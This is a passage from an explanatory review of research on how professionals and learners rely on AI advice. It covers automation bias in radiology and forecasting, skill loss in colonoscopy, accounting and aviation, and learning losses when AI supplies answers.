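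The limited evidence about professionals suggests that they may make poor use of accurate advice from algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found that people who make forecasts for a living relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made them less accurate. Doctors may do something similar. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% and those who couldn't scored 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression or asked the model poor questions.

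Some people don't look at the advice at all. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's game, players had to type a code within ten seconds to see a personal AI's forecast. They obtained the forecast in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 30% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 players never obtained it in any round that required a code.

### Following wrong advice

In the best-known experiment on automation bias with AI, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (*Automation Bias in Mammography*, 2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each image and believed it came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

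| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Implied total for the 40 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

*AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a release from the journal's publisher, reports that the very experienced group had more than 15 years of experience on average. Wrong suggestions still misled them more often than not. A radiologist who copied every suggestion would have been right on 28 of the 40 images, or 70%. The inexperienced readers did worse than that because they gave the wrong category for about a fifth of the images where the suggestion was right and about four fifths of those where it was wrong. In Guo and colleagues' terms, much of their problem was that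 they followed the system on the wrong images. Telling them to trust it less would have made them reject more good suggestions as well as more bad ones.

This probably happens less often in clinics than it did in the experiment. Sánchez notes that real systems make far fewer errors and that no patient's care depended on the answers. The researchers also never had the radiologists read the same images without suggestions, a limitation they acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the 12 images may have been difficult enough that the radiologists would have misread them anyway.

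A smaller experiment, reported in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in 19 of 30 readings without AI and 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 19 of 30 either way. This suggests that unaided skill protects people from AI errors. The result may not hold in larger studies, because wrong suggestions often misled the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' study.

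AI can also mislead people by omission. Sánchez describes a study in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain detected 71% of certain cancers when working alone, but only 39% when working with an AI that had failed to mark those cancers. An analyst might likewise skip a possibility because the AI's explanation doesn't mention it.

People may make these mistakes with human advice too. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, identical wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert. How an office arranges the work also matters. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. They accepted more wrong figures when they had to correct any error they flagged. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, while bonuses for accuracy had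 no consistent effect.

Automation bias is harder to detect in forecasting than in radiology, and perhaps harder to avoid, because a radiologist can look at the image again, while a forecaster usually has nothing so definite to compare with the AI's answer. The most obvious way to test for it would be to give forecasters deliberately flawed AI advice along with the evidence that contradicts it.

### Trials with forecasters

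*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that came close to such a test. In November 2023, the researchers asked 991 people to forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December. One group could consult a GPT-4 Turbo model instructed to reason like a superforecaster. A second group had the same model, instructed to be overconfident and ignore base rates. The control group had an older, weaker model instructed not to give forecasts.

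The good assistant reduced people's errors by 24% compared with the control group, and the flawed one by 28%. The difference was not significant, even though the flawed assistant's own forecasts were much worse. For example, its forecast of the number of migrants was almost six times the true figure, while the good assistant's was 20% too high. One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, accounts for much of the result. Without it, the good assistant reduced errors by 41% and the flawed one by 29%, but the researchers made that comparison only after seeing the data.

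Even a flawed assistant may help people who have no idea what size of number to expect. That would make the result less relevant to experienced forecasters, who already know to look up last December's figure. The trial also can't show how people used the advice, because it didn't record their forecasts before they opened the chat. A participant who copied the AI looks the same as one who reached a similar number independently. Because the control group also had an AI, the trial compares two kinds of assistance rather than assistance with none.

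Later studies have set a harder test by comparing people with AI to the AI alone. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had people and AI models predict which projects on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter would raise the most money. The correlation between predicted and actual rankings ranged from 0.04 to 0.45 for the human evaluators and was 0.74 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Teams that combined people and AI did not beat that model. This comparison is somewhat unfair, since nobody could have known in advance which model would do best.

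*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) reports more mixed results from prediction markets on whether published findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Markets that combined people and AI had the lowest error in sociology and political science, but markets with only people did best in psychology. People may therefore add more in some fields than in others, although the study doesn't establish why.

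### Ming's pilot

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) studied how people used AI as well as how accurate they were. The main study had 78 people from Berkeley, California, in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and fourteen each had access to one of four language models, ranging from small open models to Gemini 3 Pro. The questions were 30 live contracts on Polymarket, a real-money prediction market, and resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Each team received ten at random. Team members worked together, but each entered their own forecast.

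Ming then sorted the people who had AI into three groups. "Automators" adopted the AI's answer with little reasoning of their own. "Validators" used the AI to check a guess they had already made, and "Cyborgs" reasoned back and forth with it. The scores are Brier scores multiplied by 100, so someone who always answered 50% would score 25.

| Forecaster | People | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
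| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
| Automators | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| Validators | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
| Cyborgs | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| AIs alone, average of four | – | 5.5 | – |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 | – |

Most people with AI did worse than the AI would have done alone. The Validators also did worse than people with no AI, and on average worse than they would have done by answering 50% every time. They may have treated the AI's agreement as independent support for their guess and become overconfident. Only the Cyborgs scored better than the AIs. According to Ming's notes, they thought about what might intervene or what the market had missed, and left the parts of the question that depended on data to the AI.

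The pilot can't establish that people should argue with the AI. It had only nine Cyborgs and nine Validators, and Ming, the sole author, classified them afterwards and reports no check by a second person. People also chose their own style, and the Cyborgs scored much higher than the other AI users on intellectual humility and curiosity, and somewhat higher on reasoning tests. Among people working without AI, all these traits were associated with better forecasts. The Cyborgs might therefore have been the best forecasters anyway, and the pilot can't rule this out because they never forecast alone. The Validators' poor result is likewise not evidence against recording a forecast first, because they also chose their style and Ming did not measure how far they moved from their first guesses.

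Some of the numbers are also hard to explain. People who adopted an AI's answer should score about as well as the AI, but the Automators scored 10.4 when even the weakest of the four models scored 7.1. The scores of people working without AI had a typical spread of only about 0.9 points. Teams answered different sets of ten questions, and luck in which questions they drew would normally spread scores like these by several points. Ming acknowledges the low variation but does not explain it. One person's Brier score was negative, which is impossible, and Ming excluded it.

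Ming writes that the Cyborgs matched or exceeded the market's accuracy. Some individuals may have beaten the market, but the group's average of 3.8 is slightly worse than the market's 3.5. The comparison is rough because Ming did not control when people made their forecasts relative to when the market price was recorded. Ming plans to do so in a larger study and also to try assigning people to styles, which would be a much better test.

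In a separate pilot, 30 people used a small open model that Ming had retrained to withhold answers and ask questions that prompted reasoning. Nine (30%) became Cyborgs, compared with 21% of the AI users in the main study, but with groups this small, chance could easily produce that difference. These Cyborgs scored 4.2, about as well as those in the main study. Withholding answers removed the Automators' gain in accuracy. The people Ming classed as would-be Automators scored 14.9, no better than people without AI, since they had no answer to copy. The pilot did not test whether they learned anything. Users rated their satisfaction with the model at 1 to 2 out of 10.

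### No test without the AI

None of these experiments measured how well people performed alone after using the AI. Schoenegger and colleagues collected all their forecasts on one day, and Ming's AI users had no final round without it. A Cyborg's score of 3.8 therefore measures only performance with the AI's help.

Kovach and colleagues come closest, because their participants judged every photograph before seeing the AI's answer. The accuracy of these first guesses showed no clear trend over the 160 rounds. But the experiment took about 40 minutes, and participants had good reason to keep trying because their first guess was as likely as their final one to determine their bonus. Analysts whose employers score only the final forecast have less reason to put effort into a first guess, and they may use the AI for years. Sánchez searched four medical databases in the summer of 2026 for evidence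 on how doctors perform without AI after using it routinely, and found one study, of doctors who perform colonoscopies.

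## Skill loss in experienced professionals

When an experienced person starts to do worse without AI, they may have lost some ability, they may be putting in less effort or attention, or the work may have become harder for reasons unrelated to the AI. Suppose an analyst's unaided Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.18 after a year with an AI forecaster. The analyst might have forgotten how to choose a good reference class, might no longer bother to look for one, or might have had a year of difficult questions. The colonoscopy study that Sánchez found is the best-known evidence of deskilling by AI, and it is consistent with all three explanations.

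### The Polish colonoscopy study

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of doctors' performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems help by marking possible growths on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after its arrival to give the doctors time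 to get used to the system. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years of experience.

| | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |
| Adenomas per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 | – |
| Advanced adenomas per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 | – |
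| Examinations that found cancer | 0.8% | 1.2% | – |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance is an unlikely explanation. Adjusting for differences between the patients gave an odds ratio of 0.69, which would lower a detection rate of 28.4% to about 21.5%.

### Objections to the study

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of other changes that happened at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Patients examined without AI in the second period were slightly younger than those in the first (median age 59, down from 62), and more of them were men (45%,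 up from 38%). Doctors find more adenomas in men and fewer in younger people, so these changes push the detection rate in opposite directions.

Adjusting for differences between the patients barely changed the estimate, but researchers can only adjust for what the centres recorded. In more than a third of cases, they did not know why the patient was having a colonoscopy. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, considers differences between the patients a major concern and notes that the paper doesn't fully explain how patients entered the later group. The study also had no comparison group of similar centres without AI, which would have shown whether detection fell that winter anyway.

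Zhou also objects that the researchers had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera back out. Doctors who hurry see less, so the doctors in the study could have missed more without losing any ability. They might have sped up because relying on AI had made them less careful, or because of schedule changes unrelated to AI.

Other critics, including Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, find a genuine loss of skill hard to reconcile with the measures that did not fall significantly. These measures are weaker evidence against skill loss than they appear. The number of adenomas per examination fell by 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, but the estimate was less precise and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.071). Detection of advanced adenomas and cancers did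 not fall. However, as the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique says in UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, cancers and large growths are much easier to see than small ones. A doctor who had become less attentive would miss the small ones first. Still, the lack of a fall in detection of advanced adenomas and cancers suggests that patients suffered less harm than the six-point drop in the detection rate implies.

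The drop was also uneven. From the paper's counts, the detection rate fell from 39.7% to 27.6% at the best centre, but only from 21.7% to 20.9% at the weakest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. That could explain why the rate fell most at the best centres, but it explains the overall drop poorly, because the four centres were not chosen for having high detection rates that autumn. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the fourteen men. The five women therefore account for about two thirds of the missing detections, so something specific to them or their workplaces could have produced most of the result.

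### The researchers' explanation

Budzyń and colleagues chose short periods because experienced doctors' skills are unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. But the short periods also make it less likely that these doctors lost their ability. They had decades of practice and still did nearly half of their examinations in the later period without AI, so their skill had little chance to decay through lack of use.

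The researchers' own explanation is closer to reduced effort. They suggest that people who rely on AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they have to decide without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. Both suggest that attention can change long before a skill has time to decay. But Zhou points out that the eye-movement experiment did not test how using AI affects doctors' later performance.

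In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose that doctors may shift their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing the whole bowel lining to view or judging which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and argue that it is harmless as long as institutions preserve the skills people need when the AI fails. The study did not measure whether the doctors improved at these other tasks. Replying to these and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

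### Detection with AI was also low

The detection rate with AI was 25.3%, about three percentage points higher than without AI in the same months but three points lower than before the centres introduced AI. Chance could easily produce either difference. Still, the 25.3% is surprisingly low. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%. If the Polish centres had gained the same eight points and nothing else had changed, they would have reached about 36%.

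One possible reason is that the later patients had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate with and without AI. Another is that the doctors searched less carefully even when the AI was on. The AI can only mark what the camera shows, so it can't find adenomas in parts of the bowel that the doctor never inspects. The system may also have helped less in these centres than AI did in the trials. Because the first explanation involves no change in the doctors, the AI-assisted figure is a reason to doubt that deskilling caused the whole drop.

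In Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds*, Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, suggests that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in their comparison groups had already lost skill from using it. If those doctors had lost six points, their decline would account for most of the eight-point gain.

In a large American study, *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy*, Dominitz, Gawron and colleagues (2026) randomised whole facilities, so most doctors in the comparison group worked where the devices had not been installed. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports that detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at 42 veterans' facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at 97 that did not. The difference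 between these changes, about five points, is smaller than the gains in the earlier trials, but it is unlikely to be due to deskilling among the comparison doctors. The figures don't separate examinations with and without AI, so they can't show what happened to unaided skill.

### Results from Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Three of them did better afterwards than before they had AI, and three did worse. The less experienced doctors showed no significant loss either.

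This study is the best evidence against lasting skill loss in colonoscopy, but it doesn't rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval extends to a fall of about five points, nearly as large as the Polish fall. The study also didn't count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, which an inattentive doctor would be most likely to miss. Because AI didn't improve the experienced doctors' results, they may never have relied on it much.

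Pedersen and colleagues suggest both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. If AI mainly makes people less attentive, their performance might recover once they know AI is no longer available. The Norwegian doctors also did many examinations in the final phase, so practice could have reversed a small loss of ability.

A three-year Japanese study fits this account less well, because its doctors kept switching between rooms with and without AI, much as the Polish doctors switched between days with and without it. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at one centre. Without AI, doctors who had started with high detection rates improved, and the others showed no significant change. Ordinary learning over the three years could have hidden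 some skill loss. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the results reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

The Japanese results also prompted a dispute about invasive cancer, which doctors found in 1.8% of examinations without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East, in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), suggest that AI may distract doctors by drawing their attention to trivial growths. In their *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers answer that the numbers were small (31 cancers against 16) and that unmeasured differences between the patients were a more likely cause. If such differences were the cause, the two groups were less alike than the researchers intended, which also makes their reassuring result harder to interpret.

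### An accounting firm without its software

Unlike the Polish doctors, who practised without AI every week, a group of accountants went years without doing a task themselves before their employer withdrew the software that did it. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, studied an IT services firm that had automated its accounting for fixed assets, such as machines and buildings. This work involves spreading each asset's cost over its useful life. For example, a €100,000 machine expected to last ten years loses €10,000 of its book value each year. If the owner sells it for €30,000 after six years, when its book value is €40,000, the accounts must show a loss of €10,000. The sums are easy, but an accountant has to know which rule applies when a company sells, repairs or writes off an asset.

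The software seemed to work well until managers decided to stop using it. Withdrawing it was, in effect, an unplanned test of the staff's unaided skill. They found that they could no longer do the work, which caused serious problems for clients, as Rinta-Kahila explained in Digital Nation's *AI and skillsets*.

The researchers' later paper on the same firm, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), describes how this happened. As people relied more on the software, they paid less attention to what it was doing, to keeping up their own skills and to checking its results. These habits can reinforce one another, since someone who no longer understands a calculation can't check it properly and has to trust the software more. Workers and managers may not notice the loss while the software keeps producing good results. In *Technology-induced erosion of skills*, Penttinen accepts that organisations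 must let some obsolete skills go, but sees a problem when workers remain accountable for tasks they no longer understand well enough to take over.

Lost ability is a much better explanation here than in the Polish study. The accountants had urgent reasons to do the work properly once clients were affected, so lack of effort can't easily explain their failure. But a case study of one firm doesn't measure how much skill people lost. Some staff may have joined after the software arrived and never learned the task (never-skilling). The firm may also have lacked written procedures for doing the work by hand. And researchers are more likely to write about a firm that got into trouble than about one whose staff coped.

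### Airline pilots

Margondai and colleagues summarise a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues, in which pilots who relied on cockpit automation largely kept their ability to control an aircraft by hand. Their thinking skills held up less well, including their ability to keep track of the aircraft's situation, work out what had failed and decide what to do next. Automation also made their minds wander more.

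The evidence is mixed on whether pilots keep their manual flying skills when they rely on automation. In their reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors cite a different study, in which heavy use of automation weakened these skills. Both findings could be true, since pilots differ in how often they fly by hand and some manoeuvres demand more precision than others. Neither finding suggests that reasoning is less prone to decay than physical skill.

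The mind-wandering result suggests how reduced attention could erode skill. A pilot who spends thousands of hours in the cockpit but stops following the flight gets little practice at deciding what to do next. If skills are lost this way, rules that make pilots fly by hand may do little for the skills most at risk. An analyst who reads AI forecasts every day without thinking about them could have the same problem.

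### Telling the explanations apart

The three explanations predict different results if researchers collect the right data:

| Evidence | Lost ability | Reduced effort or attention | Changed circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the drop | Gradual, as practice lapses | Can be immediate | Follows the change in the work |
| Similar people who never had AI | No drop | No drop | The same drop |
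| Strong reasons to try hard | Little improvement | Large improvement | Little improvement |
| After the AI is withdrawn | Slow recovery, through practice | Quick recovery | No recovery until the work changes back |

A comparison group matters most, because without one researchers can't tell whether the people or the work changed. Records of how professionals work, such as doctors' withdrawal times during colonoscopies, help show whether they are trying less hard. But lost ability can also change how long people take, so these records are most useful alongside a test on which people have good reason to try hard.

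By these standards, reduced attention and changed circumstances are both more likely than lost ability to explain the drop in the Polish study, since it came within months and the doctors were still practising. The evidence doesn't show which of the two mattered more. The accounting firm is the clearest case of lost ability, and the pilots probably both lost some ability and paid less attention.

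### What to expect among forecasters

Forecasters will probably reduce their effort before they lose skill. A doctor performing a colonoscopy without AI still has to examine the whole bowel, but an analyst without AI can skip nearly all the research and submit a plausible number within a minute. An analyst can also drop a habit, such as starting from a base rate, within a week and, at first, resume it just as quickly.

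Professionals are more likely to lose ability after a year or more without real practice. The skills most at risk are probably those that require judgment, such as choosing between two reasonable reference classes or deciding how far a piece of news should move a forecast. For example, an analyst might still understand what a 95% probability means but no longer know when to assign one. Results from pilots suggest a similar pattern, though flying gives much faster feedback than forecasting.

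Analysts can also lose their knowledge of a subject while their reasoning stays intact. Someone who has let an AI follow Sudanese politics for two years will forecast badly on Sudan, but may recover after a few weeks of reading. A fair test of reasoning would therefore include unfamiliar subjects and give everyone time to research them.

Changed circumstances are an even bigger problem in forecasting than in medicine, because every set of questions is different. An office that compared its analysts' unaided Brier scores before and after it introduced AI would repeat the main weakness of the Polish study. In a better design, the office would give a randomly chosen half of its analysts an AI for a year, then have everyone forecast the same questions without it. Within each half, it would pay some analysts a large bonus for accuracy.

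Suppose the AI users scored 0.18 without a bonus and the others scored 0.15. If the bonus improved these scores to 0.155 and 0.145, the gap would shrink from 0.03 to 0.01, which would suggest that about two thirds of it came from reduced effort. The remaining 0.01 could come from lost ability or outdated knowledge, or the bonus may have been too small to make people try their hardest. The office should therefore also record how long analysts spend on each question and whether they look up a base rate.

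## What learners fail to learn when AI gives the answer

Beginners may never acquire a skill if an AI does the work during their training. Researchers can study this never-skilling more rigorously than deskilling, the loss of skills people already have. They can randomly assign people to practise with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without it. In the best-known experiments of this kind, AI improved people's work during practice but lowered their later test scores. Other experiments found the reverse, and the result seems to depend on which part of the work the AI did.

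### Practice with AI, then a test without it

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each session, students practised mathematics problems with their notes and textbook, then took an exam with no help. During practice, one group also had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, another had a tutor version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of solutions, and a control group had no AI.

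Students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group on the practice problems but 17% lower on the exam. Students with the tutor scored 127% higher than the control group in practice and about the same on the exam. Practice scores were therefore a poor guide to learning, since the control group scored lowest in practice but no group beat it on the exam.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 1,222 American adults, each lasting about 15 minutes. In the first, people solved 12 fraction problems, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The model already had the solutions, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People could skip any problem, and their pay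 did not depend on their answers.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, control | Skipped after AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is unreliable. The researchers excluded people who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. People in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could still reach three by copying the AI's answers, so the exclusions removed 43 of 163 people from the control group but only 6 of 191 from the AI group. If everyone removed had scored zero on the final problems, both groups would have averaged about 55%.

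The second experiment fixed this. Everyone first tried three easy problems without AI, and the researchers excluded about 12% of each group based on those problems. They also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions to the easy problems, and removed it when they removed the AI group's sidebar. The gap shrank to six points, which is the better estimate for fractions. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.019).

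The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. People answered five questions with or without AI, then three more without it. The gap was 13 points, though this experiment was the smallest of the three.

American adults have already studied fractions at school, so these experiments are better evidence of how people work just after using AI than of whether they can learn something new. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested new learning by giving 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half also had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

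The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where the researchers did the study. The paper gives a gap of 4.15 marks out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that chance could explain. Four people in the group without AI ran out of time on the second task, but that group still learned more.

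Most of these programmers had at least four years' experience, and those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience. Never-skilling is therefore also a risk for senior people when they take on something new. For example, an analyst who has spent twenty years on European elections is close to a beginner on semiconductor supply.

### Experiments in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen group could use any AI tool. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, the control group answered 56.3% of the questions correctly, and the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher. A week later, the AI group was still 5.1 points ahead. More students in the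 AI group cheated on the first test, but the researchers estimate that this explains at most about a third of the initial gain.

Contractor and Reyes also compared 13 randomised experiments on AI and learning. On average, AI raised later scores by 0.18 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely students' scores vary). The plain chatbot in the Turkish school lowered them by 0.19. Losses often came from experiments where the AI could do the practice for the learner, and gains from those where it acted more like a coach.

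Students in this study could have had an ordinary chatbot do everything, but many mostly asked it to explain things. The AI group spent 12% less time writing and 10% more time reading and searching, so the AI did some of the drafting and left students more time to study the topic, which is what the test measured. In the Turkish school, by contrast, the exam tested problem solving, the same work that students could hand to the AI.

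Analysts who have an AI write up their reasons might lose little forecasting skill, but those who let it pick the reference class and give the probability miss the practice they need.

### Possible reasons for the losses

One explanation is that people remember things better when they have to recall them or work them out, which psychologists call effortful retrieval. Copying an answer skips this. The explanation fits the Turkish results. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that students often asked the plain chatbot for solutions and copied them, but asked the tutor for help or tried answers themselves. It also fits the programming study, where people who retyped the AI's code by hand, which takes time but no recall, scored no better than those who pasted it. Still, the tutor differed from the chatbot in several ways at once, and none of these experiments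 varied retrieval by itself.

Shen and Tamkin put more weight on the explanation that programmers learn from their mistakes. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors, while the typical AI user ran into one. Many of the extra errors involved ideas specific to Trio that the quiz also tested. The gap in quiz scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, as would be expected if mistakes help programmers learn, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

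People may need to fix errors themselves to learn from them, rather than watch an AI do it. Four people who repeatedly asked the AI to check or fix their code averaged only 24% on the quiz. But they may have scored poorly because they were the weakest programmers and needed the most help. An experiment could separate these explanations by planting the same errors in everyone's code and randomly choosing who must fix them without the AI.

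Liu and colleagues emphasise persistence. They suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder, and that people who never work alone don't find out what they are capable of. The experiments measured neither effect directly, but they did record how often people skipped a problem. Even if everyone who skipped could have found the right answer, the extra skipping would explain only about half of the gap in each experiment. In the second experiment, the difference in skipping was also small enough to be due to chance. But people can also give up by entering a careless answer, so reduced effort could explain more than half of the gap.

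If reduced effort is the main cause, the loss may be brief. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the AI, so they don't know whether the effect lasted an hour. Their participants also had no financial reason to persist, unlike a forecaster whose employer scores the result.

The evidence on false confidence is the most mixed. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that people often overestimate their understanding when they practise with help they won't have in the test. The Turkish students who used the plain chatbot did not think they had learned less. *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026), a study of 85 people, found that users of a standard chatbot learned the least of any group but felt they understood the material well.

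But the programmers who used AI rated their own learning lower than the others, and some said they had been "lazy" or still had gaps in their understanding. In Contractor and Reyes's study, students who used AI estimated that it had raised their scores on the later test by 3.8 points, close to the actual 5.1. Students who had not used it guessed that it would have raised scores by 25 points. Both studies asked these questions after a test without AI, which may have shown people what they didn't know. A trainee forecaster who always has AI help doesn't get that feedback.

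False confidence also can't explain a low score on a test taken minutes after practice, unless it made people stop paying attention during it. False confidence is more dangerous later, when people who think they have learned something see no reason to study it. Nobody in these experiments could choose to study more, so the results can't show how much harm this does.

### People who asked for explanations

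Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers who had AI and sorted them into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | People | Quiz score | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
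| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly had the AI check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |

The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 69%, almost the same as programmers without AI, so these ways of using AI at best preserved learning. The 86% in the first row comes from just two people.

Liu and colleagues found something similar in their second experiment. People who said they had used the AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification and 77% for the control group.

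These people chose how to use the AI, so their results don't show that learners should ask for hints. Someone who asks why an answer is right may be more curious, more able or more willing to work, and might have done well anyway. Anthropic therefore says that its analysis of the six patterns does not establish a causal link.

In Liu and colleagues' data, the 37 people who had access to the AI but reported not using it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 percentage points more than the control group. Neither group got help from AI, so the AI can't have caused the difference. The people who didn't use it were probably more motivated or more able to begin with. A similar difference in motivation or ability could explain why people who asked for hints did 11 percentage points better than people who asked for answers.

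The researchers point out that the groups scored similarly on the three easy problems at the start. Those who later asked for hints had done slightly worse on them than those who later asked for answers. This makes a large difference in basic arithmetic unlikely, but three easy problems don't measure how hard someone will work on a difficult one. The people who ignored the AI also started with about the same score as the control group, yet finished well ahead of it.

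Contractor and Reyes's comparison has the same limitation, because the students chose how to use the AI. Those who had it do the work wrote much better essays than the control group while they had access to it, but a week later their essays were about as good as the control group's. Those who used it for explanations kept more of their gain on the knowledge test. The Turkish experiment avoids this problem because the researchers decided at random who got the tutor. It supports giving learners a system built to offer hints, but doesn't show that people with an ordinary chatbot would learn more if a manager told them to ask for explanations.

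### Judging whether news is real

Forecasting has little in common with solving fractions or writing code, because forecasters must decide how much to trust incomplete evidence. The closest study to that kind of judgment is *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), in which 67 American and British adults judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fabricated.

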